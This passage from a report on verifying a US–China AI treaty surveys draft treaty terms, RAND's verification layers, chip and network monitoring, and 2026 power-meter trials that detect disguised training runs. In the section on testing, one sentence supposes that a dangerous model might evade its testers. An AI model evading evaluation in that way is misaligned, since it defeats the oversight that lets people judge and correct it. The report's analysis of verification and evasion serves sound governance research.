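Scher and colleagues accept both points and conclude that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model. They judged that the models of August 2025 could not obviously do much to advance research on superintelligence. That judgement now looks outdated, because AI does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. A government that adopted the draft today would probably also need strict controls on inference, which the draft only outlines.

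### Checking a ban on research

The draft would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered computers, and on faster or more efficient chips. A division of the technical body would decide which topics to ban and which to watch. Member countries would have to stop people in their territory from publishing or teaching banned work. In the United States, that might violate the constitutional right to free speech. The nearest American precedent is the rule that privately developed nuclear ideas are automatically secret, and the courts have never settled whether that rule is lawful.

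Each government would punish offenders at home, while American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. A government could keep track of that many people. But the draft also covers new approaches that might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues admit would be harder to detect.

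The list of approved methods is the draft's best check. If inspectors found an unlisted method in a monitored run, they would have evidence of banned research without guessing at anyone's purpose. A government could avoid detection by saving its discoveries for a secret project or until it withdrew from the treaty. AI research might be even easier to hide than the Soviet germ-weapons programme, since it needs no fermenters. Whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers protection and asylum, might reveal more than the auditors, as defectors did in the Soviet case.

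### What each country would give up

Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its lead. They estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, so they think the United States would be giving up little compared with the danger. It would also lose the benefit of having more chips, because a country with a million H100s and one with a thousand could both train only up to 10^24 FLOP.

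The trade rules would hurt Washington more. Sales of AI chips between members would normally go through, so the United States would have to reverse most of the export controls it tightened again in November 2026. It could still refuse to sell China chipmaking machines, because those sales would need the council's consent. China would gain chips, but only under supervision, and the limits on chip research could leave its own industry permanently behind. Beijing has been trying hard to end its dependence on foreign chips, so this might be as difficult for China as losing the lead would be for the United States.

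Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for such a bargain. MIRI replies that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a disaster or a near miss. That is possible, but alarm can also speed up a race, as it did in Moscow after Hiroshima. For the draft to work, both governments would have to fear superintelligence in anyone's hands, including their own. If they did, neither would gain much by cheating, and the agreement would depend less on threats of force.

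### Testing instead of a ban

A less restrictive treaty could use the size of a training run to decide which models need more scrutiny. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that any model whose training exceeds a set threshold should be tested by a public body, such as a national AI safety institute. Its developer would also face audits of its security and management. Cloud companies would have to know who their customers were, and governments would oversee the chip supply chain to check that everyone complied.

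FLOP's weakness as a measure matters less under this design. If the threshold is too low, a harmless model has to pass an unnecessary test, whereas the MIRI draft would ban it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* favours using thresholds this way, to trigger further scrutiny. Companies could keep competing and the United States could keep its lead, so both governments would find it easier to sign.

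The main objection is that a full test comes after the developer has built the model. If the model is already dangerous, a thief could copy its weights, or it might evade its testers. Tests during training would reduce the risk, but testers can miss some of a model's abilities, and the two countries would need to agree on what counts as a failure. Each would also depend on the other's institute to report bad results about companies in the institute's own country. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods would be a useful start on the technical part of that problem, but it would not oblige anyone to stop a model that failed.

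## How inspectors could check what AI data centres are doing

To check a cap on training, or a rule that companies must test their models, inspectors would need to know what a data centre's chips had been doing. They could not learn this by looking at the building, because the same chips can train a banned model one week and answer customers' questions the next. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, describes six ways to find out. It calls them layers because each could in principle verify an agreement alone, and several together would make up for one another's failures.

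The methods are meant for large projects, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Two thousand H100s working for two months would do about 4 × 10^24 FLOP at the rate assumed earlier. So even a small violation by this definition would use about four times the compute limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

### Declared and undeclared use

Operators would first declare which large clusters of chips they own and what they have used them for, including the models, data and code. Inspectors would then have four questions to answer:

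- Did the declared jobs run as the operator described them?
- Did those jobs follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centres also do other work?
- Does the country have hidden data centres, or large numbers of chips scattered over many small sites?

A government that wanted to cheat would choose the violation inspectors were least likely to detect. Suppose they would catch a false description 95% of the time, undeclared work at a known site 80% of the time, and a hidden site 30% of the time. The government would build a hidden site, and the whole scheme would be only 30% effective, however much the inspectors spent on the other checks. Because two small violations could add up to a large one, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the real limit.

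How inspectors would check that a declared job followed the rules depends on the agreement. They might only have to confirm the size of a training run, or they might have to run safety tests on the finished model, and the science of such tests is still weak. Baker and colleagues leave that problem to others, but warn that a government could prove it had obeyed a technical rule that did nothing to reduce the danger.

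### Security features inside the chips

The first layer relies on the AI chips and would give inspectors the most direct view of the work. Many chips already have secure boot, a feature that lets them start only with approved basic software. That software could record each job and sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip. A finished model would then come with a certificate showing which code and data had produced it.

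But the inspectors would have to trust the companies that designed and made the chip, and trust that its owner had not tampered with it. Neither government is likely to trust the other that far. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in a chip it sold to Chinese customers. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

Such features also have a poor record. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020. By Intel's count, 55 vulnerabilities in security technologies of this kind from Intel and its competitor AMD came to light in 2024. Manufacturers often cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

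Before governments could rely on this layer, chipmakers would have to adopt security designs that outside experts had tried and failed to break. Engineers would also need software that could identify the model and data in a job even when the operator tried to disguise them.

Chips could also be designed to work only with a current licence, but whoever issued the licences could then shut down a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version in which the operator would issue its own licences from a few known chips, and inspectors would learn of every licence but could not refuse one.

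### Taps on the network

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results. In the second layer, devices called network taps would copy some of this traffic, and inspectors would compare it with what the declared job should have produced. Engineers could add taps to existing data centres. The two governments could agree on a simple, public design for the taps, and each could take randomly chosen ones apart to look for hidden functions.

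Tapping the connections next to each chip would reveal the most, but these carry about a terabyte a second, and manufacturers build some of them into the same package as the chip. Taps between servers would be easier to install but would miss whatever the chips inside one server sent each other. Traffic between servers can still reach 100 gigabytes a second, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps would have to keep random samples. Proving from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared code is still an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

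A design from 2026 avoids the inside of the data centre and monitors its connection to the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway device that all traffic would pass through. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. The device would work as follows:

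1. It overwrites the parts of each message that could hide a signal, and sends messages on at fixed times so that their timing cannot carry one either.
2. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends only these to the inspectors. The operator keeps the contents.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The operator must deliver the matching contents to a secure facility, where computers check them against the hashes and against the declared jobs.

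Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything that reaches the inspectors, so the operator can check that they receive only hashes. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two.

The inspectors would not have to check every hash. If a fraction f of the records is false and they check k at random, the chance that they find at least one false record is

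**1 − (1 − f)^k.**

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks would find at least one false record 96% of the time, whatever the size of the data centre.

Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the device in hardware, though they think a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of a building, but it would not stop the work. Some information could also leak out alongside a model's ordinary answers. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a site with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days.

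Inspectors could also limit the traffic rather than interpret it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. A group could still send text to customers, but the groups could not easily train a large model together. Inspectors would not need access to anyone's code, so a government might accept this more easily. However, the method depends on training needing fast connections, which is becoming less true. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, or weights, over ordinary internet connections between continents.

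### Re-running part of a job

Inspectors can confirm a declared training run by repeating only part of it. During a long run, developers regularly save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. An inspector can choose a checkpoint, run the declared code on the declared data from there, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. To check inference, the inspector can put a sample of customers' questions to the declared model again and compare its answers with the original ones.

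The same formula for random checks applies here. If a tenth of the segments in a run are false, 30 checks will include at least one of them 96% of the time. In a run with 10,000 segments, those checks would repeat only 0.3% of the work. This assumes that inspectors can recognise a false segment, which is hard for two reasons.

One difficulty is that honest results do not always match exactly, because computers round numbers and a chip that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different total. Inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to accept, and a dishonest operator might exploit that margin. Progress on this has been fairly quick. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software in 2026 that makes a large model give identical results each time, apparently with little loss of speed.

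A developer might also fake records that pass the check without doing the training run they describe. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to impose conditions such as starting weights and an order of training data that the developer could not have chosen. Inspectors can also test whether each checkpoint has best memorised the data it should have seen most recently. Researchers have tried such tests in only a few experiments. Inspectors also cannot impose a random order when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as often happens in current training.

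Re-running therefore gives strong statistical evidence but not proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares it with zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique that lets anyone confirm a computation without seeing the data behind it. With such proofs, neither government would have to trust any hardware, but producing them for large AI models still takes a very large amount of computation.

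### How the weights stay secret

An operator would have to let inspectors test its weights, data and code without letting them take any of it. Confidential Computing, a security feature in some AI chips, keeps a program and its data hidden from everyone, including the machine's owner, while the program runs. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But it has the same weaknesses as other security features built into chips, and Ansari reports that it does not yet work across the large clusters used for frontier training.

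The main alternative is a small data centre that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and run the computers, so they could be sure the tests were genuine. The operator would control the room, block radio signals, and search people on their way out. Models and data could enter, but only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", could leave. A data centre of this kind is also central to Harack and colleagues' plan for verifying rules on AI computing.

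One such result would reveal almost nothing about a model. Inspectors who could ask thousands of detailed questions would gradually learn more, so the governments would have to agree in advance how much information could leave the room. They would also have to agree on which computers to use. A Chinese developer's code may run properly only on Chinese chips, which American inspectors would have reason to distrust. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the code to run on the inspectors' own chips and comparing the results.

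Operators would also need to keep their records long enough for inspectors to check them. Storing data costs roughly 0.01% as much as processing it with a large model. Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle than cost, because customers' questions to a model can include medical records or state secrets. Large customers could store their own records and produce them on request, and operators could delete other customers' records after a few days if nothing looked wrong.

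### Accounting for the chips' time

Re-running declared jobs can confirm them but cannot reveal a job the operator left out. The third layer looks for undeclared work by measuring how much work the chips could have done and subtracting what the operator declared. Sensors outside the chips would record electricity use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. The sensors are simple devices that reveal little about a model, and technicians can attach them to existing equipment. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a power meter alone cannot confirm that the declared work took place, so re-running is still needed.

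In the simplest version, inspectors use meters only to find out how long the chips were running. They then work out how much of that time the declared jobs explain:

**chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (a chip's top speed per hour × share of capacity used).**

A site with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (40% of an H100's top speed), would do about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days (7.2 million chip-hours). A 10% error in the inspectors' estimate of that total would be as large as a training run of 10^24 FLOP.

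Suppose the operator declares jobs totalling 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and re-running confirms them. Inspectors who assume the chips ran at 40% of top speed will find that the jobs account for about 6.5 million chip-hours. The remaining 0.7 million would have been enough for a secret run of 10^24 FLOP. But an honest operator whose chips ran at 36% of top speed would produce the same figures. If the inspectors assume 36% to avoid accusing that operator, another operator that reaches 40% could declare the same jobs and still have time for the secret run.

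The problem gets worse as data centres grow:

| Chips at the site | Work done in 30 days | Error as large as one 10^24 run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^24 FLOP | 100% |
| 10,000 | 10^25 FLOP | 10% |
| 100,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10^27 FLOP | 0.1% |

Errors also build up over time. If inspectors at the 10,000-chip site reduced their error to 2%, an operator could still hide 10^24 FLOP over five months.

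The share of capacity used is hard to estimate because it can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, the chips and the skill of the engineers. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume a high figure, so that an efficient operator could not hide spare capacity. To protect honest operators from false alarms, inspectors could help them use their chips more efficiently. It would be odd for the United States to give China this help, though the gains would be limited.

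Inspectors could instead estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use. But training software often repeats calculations to save memory, so a chip does more operations than the model strictly needs. Inspectors could also compare the pattern of power use over time with what the declared job should produce. Classifiers have recognised AI training from such measurements with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari, but only in data centres where nobody was trying to disguise the work.

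Both governments would have to trust the sensors, which they could make from a shared design and seal against tampering. The harder task is to build reliable models of how each kind of job uses each kind of chip. Installing the sensors would also be a large task, because precise measurements might require one for every chip, or millions in total. One per rack would be much cheaper but less accurate.

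### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

The other three layers depend on people. Training a frontier model takes a large staff, and any of them might notice something wrong. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini. Those lists probably leave out most of the people who build and maintain the data centres, who might also notice something wrong.

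Whistleblowers need a safe way to report what they know, and encrypted messages offer little protection if an employer monitors their screens. Under the RAND proposal, governments would therefore require relevant employees to visit an office that the inspectors control. Everyone would go regularly and stay for the same length of time, so a visit would not identify anyone as a whistleblower. An engineer could read the declaration about their own project there and say whether it was true. To protect trade secrets, the two governments would agree beforehand which subjects employees could discuss. Rewards and offers of asylum might persuade more people to speak.

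Inspectors would interview staff and look for answers that contradicted each other or the declarations. This works only if the people who know about a violation lie badly. Baker and colleagues say that better lie detectors would help, but they do not recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

The main weakness of both methods is that a government can keep a secret among a few loyal people, as Moscow did at the Vector virus institute. A secret AI project would probably need more people today than the 30 or so who had clearance at Vector. But the number may fall as AI takes over more of the research, which would leave inspectors with fewer people to ask.

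National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from them rather than from its own inspectors. However, publishing the evidence may expose its source, and keeping it secret gives other countries little reason to believe the accusation. This problem matters less between the United States and China, since each could act on its own intelligence.

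These layers need no new technology, so governments could set them up first. Nobody knows how often they would work, but they would strengthen the technical checks, because tampering with chips or sensors also requires people who might reveal it.

### Finding hidden data centres

Sensors and taps would be useless at a site that inspectors did not know about. Scher and Thiergart think following the chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Few factories can make advanced chips (fewer than two dozen in 2023, by a count that Ansari cites), so inspectors could record every chip as it left the factory. They could then check random samples at data centres and confirm that worn-out chips were destroyed. Cameras could help to show that chips had not been moved.

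Such a register would have to begin with the chips already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to a company, but had identified the buildings for only 15%. That leaves 4.5 million chips without a known owner, enough for 450 clusters of 10,000. Governments could trace more than Epoch, which relies on public information, because they can demand sales records. They would still have much to check before the register was complete. After that, inspectors would mostly have to watch for new chips leaving the factories unrecorded.

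China's own chip factories would have to take part, and Beijing might see foreign inspectors there as spies on an industry it is trying to protect. Washington might have similar worries about Chinese inspectors at factories that supply American companies.

A chip could also help prove where it is. A trusted computer sends it a coded question and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply arrives within four thousandths, the round trip is at most 1,200 kilometres and the chip cannot be more than 600 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such computers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method works only if the chip's key stays secret, because anyone who copied it could answer from somewhere else.

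Satellites are better at finding large sites. AI data centres need a lot of cooling equipment, much of which is visible from above. Outsiders can also estimate a site's capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* used satellite images, regulatory filings and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that the Nebraska site had the computing capacity of 199,000 H100 chips and supplied its computers with 237 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in August 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as one of several independent checks, because companies' own publications are not enough to rely on.

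The Omaha figures imply about 1.2 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need 12 megawatts, and 1,000 would need 1.2 megawatts, which is no more than many factories use. Analysts could look for unexplained demand on the electricity grid, but they would have to rule out many buildings with legitimate uses. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and concludes that the search becomes intractable as the size limit falls. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers a less usual site, the seabed, and examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal computers there.

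Satellites are useful for detecting a secret project on the scale of today's frontier AI projects, but chip tracking is more promising for finding a smaller one. A government that hid a site would also need builders, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might report it.

### How much of this is ready

Ansari sorted 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement by how close they are to use. Some span more than one category. The table gives examples.

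| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Available now | On-site inspections, cloud companies' billing records, rough monitoring of power use |
| Available soon | Chip registers, location checks by software |
| Needs research | Counters inside chips that record operations, proof that a training run took place as declared |
| Speculative | A system in which several governments must approve each large training run with their own digital keys |

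The methods that a treaty most needs are mostly in the lower half of the table. Ansari cites an estimate that new security features in chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. By then, countries other than today's few producers may be making advanced chips, which would also weaken the register. Devices outside the chips could be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one type of secure processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

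Ansari also argues that the equipment does not need to be unbreakable. A government with a good laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but could not easily do the same to thousands. It would be enough for an attack to leave traces that an inspector could find later, like a broken seal at a nuclear plant. This reasoning does not cover a flaw planted during design or manufacturing, since every chip in the series would then have it.

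Other nuclear inspection methods may also be useful. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI versions of 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses. The agency compares what states report with what its inspectors find and with outside information, so a false report has to match both to go undetected. Krawec rates a public database of news, company announcements and chip shipments as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Wider voluntary reporting by AI companies is rated medium. A complete list of the hardware at each data centre is technically simple but rated low, because no international body has the power to demand one. The RAND scheme starts from such lists, so its first obstacle is political. The United States and China could remove that obstacle without an international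 body by agreeing to exchange their lists.

Harack and colleagues estimate that five years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable. This is fairly hopeful, because they deliberately made the problem hard. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms would soon let them do much more with the same chips. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too. Their plan would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones, which makes it considerably more ambitious than RAND's.

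Some agreements would need much less preparation. Harack and colleagues think that countries could already verify a joint project to which each contributed money or chips, because the members would see what happened to their contributions. They are most doubtful about detailed rules for AI in weapons. A drone moves around, its software is secret, and an army has good reasons to keep inspectors away from it. They expect verification of such rules to be limited even after five years of work. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described in November 2026 would be hard to verify for the same reasons if it applied to weapons in the field.

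## Measured trials of power monitoring, 2026

Sensors outside the chips are one of the methods that inspectors might use, and in 2026 researchers began to measure how well these sensors work. The experiments test whether a meter outside the operator's control can reveal that chips are training a new model when the operator says they are only running finished ones. In simulations and on single chips, it usually can. None of the studies has tried this with a real meter on a large data centre.

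### Why training has a rhythm

When thousands of chips train one model, they work in step. Each chip processes its share of the data at high power, then exchanges results with the others, and none can start the next round until the exchange is complete. According to *EasyRider* (2026), large clusters can shed 80% to 95% of their load within a fraction of a second at the end of a round, and they do so every few seconds. Most accounts describe a drop in power during the exchange, but *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes a brief spike. Either pattern repeats with every round.

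The rhythm is strong enough to show up on the electricity grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) mentions a year of measurements by the American utility Dominion that contained an oscillation of about 0.4 cycles a second. Engineers at first took it for a grid stability problem.

A chip running inference also works in short steps, but requests of different lengths join and leave at every step, so the fluctuations in its power draw are spread over many frequencies instead of concentrated at one.

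### A simulated data centre

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a whole facility could detect this beat. It used simulated readings because companies keep detailed power measurements of large data centres private. Its model of training came from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), a study of how AI affects the grid. In that model, the training cycle repeats between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second, and power falls by about 30% during each exchange. One large job took 90% of the simulated site's AI power, and eight small training jobs shared the rest. The detector had to tell whether the large job was training or inference.

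A real beat varies slightly because each round lasts until the slowest chip finishes. This makes it harder to detect with a test that looks for a single fixed frequency. When the simulated beat's frequency varied by only 0.1 cycles a second, one such test's detection rate fell from 98% to 59%.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar that follows a tone as it wanders. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and looks for the path through them, one frequency per frame, with the highest score:

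**score = (sum of L along the path − total change in frequency) ÷ 36.**

L measures how far the chosen frequency stands out in its frame (the logarithm of its power divided by the frame's median). The method counts changes in frequency in steps of one-sixteenth of a cycle per second. Training scores well because its beat stands out in frame after frame and its frequency changes slowly. With inference, the path either jumps between random peaks or follows weak ones, and both lower the score.

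The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1% of simulated inference windows exceeded it. When the operator was not trying to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of training windows, which is within four percentage points of the best possible test. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, the detection rate fell to 32%, because each reading covers about a whole cycle and the highs and lows cancel out.

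### Three false alarms a day

With a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day (288 windows × 0.01 = 2.9). If the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at a site in a day is 1 − 0.99^288, or 94%. Across the 75 sites that Epoch AI had catalogued by August 2026, inspectors would receive about 216 false alarms a day. Under the repeated game's rule of permanent retaliation, the agreement would probably collapse on its first day.

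Inspectors could raise the threshold, but they would then miss more training. It is better to judge many windows together, since a training run lasts for days or months and gives them many chances to notice it. Suppose they act only when at least ten windows in a day set off the detector:

| Share of windows that set off the detector | Average alarms a day | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (an honest site) | 3 | 0.08% |
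| 2% | 6 | 7% |
| 5% | 14 | 91% |
| 8% | 23 | Over 99.9% |

With this rule, inspectors watching 75 honest sites would wrongly suspect one about every 18 days. They would still catch nearly every run that the detector recognised in only 8% of windows.

A rule like this fixes the length of the observation in advance. Kimpson and colleagues prefer a test that inspectors can check at any time. For each window, they calculate p, the probability that an honest site would score at least as high, and convert it to a factor of 1/(2√p). The test multiplies these factors and raises the alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window with p = 0.25 gives a factor of 1, which leaves the product unchanged, while one with p = 0.0025 gives a factor of 10.

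At an honest site the factors average 1, so the product has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting that high, however long the inspectors watch. This limit also assumes that the windows are independent, and a real site's false alarms might come in clusters. The test gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest operation.

### What it costs to hide

Some disguises lower the detection rate. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds at various strengths, and the tracker still caught at least 95% of windows in 43 of the 46 settings. They later found a stronger disguise that hid 73% of windows. The whole-run test caught 44% of runs that used it within an hour and 87% within a day. More time would not have helped with most of the runs still undetected after a day, because their windows looked too much like inference for the evidence to build up.

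A small language model trained with this disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality. A different disguise needed 267% more, and the test caught every run that used it within six hours. If the first figure held for large models, an operator who wanted the benefit of a 10^24 FLOP run would have to use 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take more chips or more time. But the model in the experiment had only 30 million parameters, and nobody knows whether a frontier model would need as much extra compute.

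The 87% may also be too optimistic. It is an average over simulated runs with different characteristics, and an operator who knew the detector well might design a run to resemble the ones it missed.

A power meter is much worse at measuring how much computing took place. The same three researchers tested this on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. The chip's energy use per operation varied about 25-fold, mainly with the number format. An inspector who knew the declared format and the total energy could still miss hidden work equal to at least 41% of the chip's capacity. The researchers' upper limit was 116%, which is above 100% because the chip runs faster in some formats than in others.

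Further checks and assumptions brought the limit down to 5.9%, but one of them requires a trustworthy reading of the chip's clock speed, which inspectors cannot currently get. If 5.9% also applied to a site with 10,000 H100s, the site could hide about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a month, more than MIRI's draft treaty would allow in a single run. Inspectors could therefore use a meter to detect a breach, but they would need other methods to determine its size.

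### Measurements on real chips

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, placed the sensor much closer to the chip. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and measured the current about ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. Training was recognizable mostly by a drop in power during each round, when the chip updated the model's weights.

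They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. When tested on a disguise left out of its training data, a classifier detected three of the four at least 99% of the time, and the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time. An extra rule raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%, but the researchers wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so it might work less well against a new one. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% in the models for which the researchers measured the slowdown.

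Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used counters already built into Nvidia chips instead of an outside meter. These counters report power, temperature, memory use and similar readings once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, a classifier using these readings was 98.2% accurate, but it caught only 43% to 87% of training under the hardest disguises it had not seen. It caught at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips, which is encouraging because frontier training uses thousands.

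The classifier's false-alarm rate was 3.06%. At that rate, checking every half-minute of a day would produce about 88 false alarms per chip, so this method would need a whole-run test even more than the facility meter does. More seriously, the operator's own software reads the counters and could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if engineers can make the counters tamper-resistant. Rahman, who works at MIRI, has since planned tests with outside sensors, including a current coil, a thermal camera and microphones, according to Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*.

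### Learning what is allowed

A classifier trained on examples of cheating may miss a kind of cheating that nobody thought of. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead trained a monitor using only examples of permitted work on one H200, and it flagged anything different. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. He recorded 23.4 hours of current in total, some of it while the chip trained a small model.

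On the test day, the chip trained in bursts of five seconds to four minutes during declared inference. The monitor found all 188 scored episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. That count includes 47 episodes in which an alarm was already on when the training began.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was active for only 28 minutes of that time. The monitor raised no false alarms while the chip was active, but a test that short cannot rule out a rate of six an hour. The recordings also did not include the type of disguise that had worked best in the two earlier studies.

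The method depends on the baseline, which is the recording of permitted work that the monitor learns from. When Kimpson left idle time out of the baseline, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which inspectors would notice at once. Other errors in the baseline made the monitor miss all 188 episodes without raising any false alarms. An operator could deliberately cause a similar failure by training while inspectors recorded the baseline.

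Inspectors would therefore have to watch the operator closely during the recording and repeat the recording over several days, because the signal from permitted work changes a little from day to day. They should also occasionally run known training to check whether the monitor flags it. In one such test, the working monitor flagged every window and the silent one flagged 0.17% of them. A damaged monitor could still pass this check if it flags ordinary training but misses disguised training.

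An alarm from this monitor means that the chip did something undeclared, not necessarily training. The monitor also signalled an alarm almost the whole time the chip ran artificial test loads, which were unrelated to AI and not on the permitted list. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which requires inspectors to ask questions but does not prove a violation. The permitted list in his experiment was short, but a commercial data centre runs many models for many customers, and inspectors would need a baseline for each kind of work.

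### Innocent rhythms

The facility meter has a related problem, since activities other than training can produce the regular beat it detects. A company that runs a model over millions of documents in equal batches may create a cycle much like that of training. The chip's power-management system may do the same. On an A100, it produced a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 beats a second, inside the range that the tracker searches. An agreement might also permit small training jobs, which the meter could not easily distinguish from forbidden ones. Inspectors could list the known rhythms of each site, but they would need access to its equipment.

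Data centres also have reason to smooth out the regular swings in their power draw, because sudden changes in demand strain the grid. *EasyRider* describes equipment designed to do this. Inspectors would have to place their meter between this equipment and the chips, where the swings are still measurable.

The simulation's results depend on how accurately it models a data centre. Its model of training follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against real readings. They plan to measure training on many chips with an outside meter, but do not yet have the equipment. The chip measurements are real, but each current probe measured a single chip, and both probe studies used hardware from the same supplier, Amodo.

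### Pilots and test sites

The engineering firm Amodo is also building a pilot system on a rack of H200s. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says that the pilot will use network taps and re-run parts of the declared work, while a separate project studies power. The start-up Lucid Computing has a cabinet in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, where researchers can try out power, network and physical checks for free if they promise to publish. The company's *ai infra field guide* warns that the site is not a full training cluster and may not have AI chips.

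Lucid's more ambitious project is at a government-funded research institute in Europe that runs its own computing clusters. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month plan to install equipment on two servers, each with eight H100s, that checks where the chips are, what work they do and which model they have loaded. The institute will then attack the system using a test plan that Lucid does not see in advance, and the two have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. This is a harder test than the published experiments, in most of which the same researchers designed both the detector and the disguises.

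One of Lucid Computing's targets is to estimate the amount of computing from power use with an error of no more than 10%. That would be useful for 16 chips but too coarse for the 10,000-chip site in the earlier example. Lucid says that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack", that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that it cannot check undeclared computers.

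## What Washington and Beijing could agree to next

The equipment for checking a limit on AI training is still years away, so the two governments have to decide what to do in the meantime. Four proposals from 2026 range from the most cautious, signing nothing, to the most ambitious, preparing to slow AI development together. The success of any of them depends largely on whether each government believes what the other says about the danger.

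### Talk, but sign nothing

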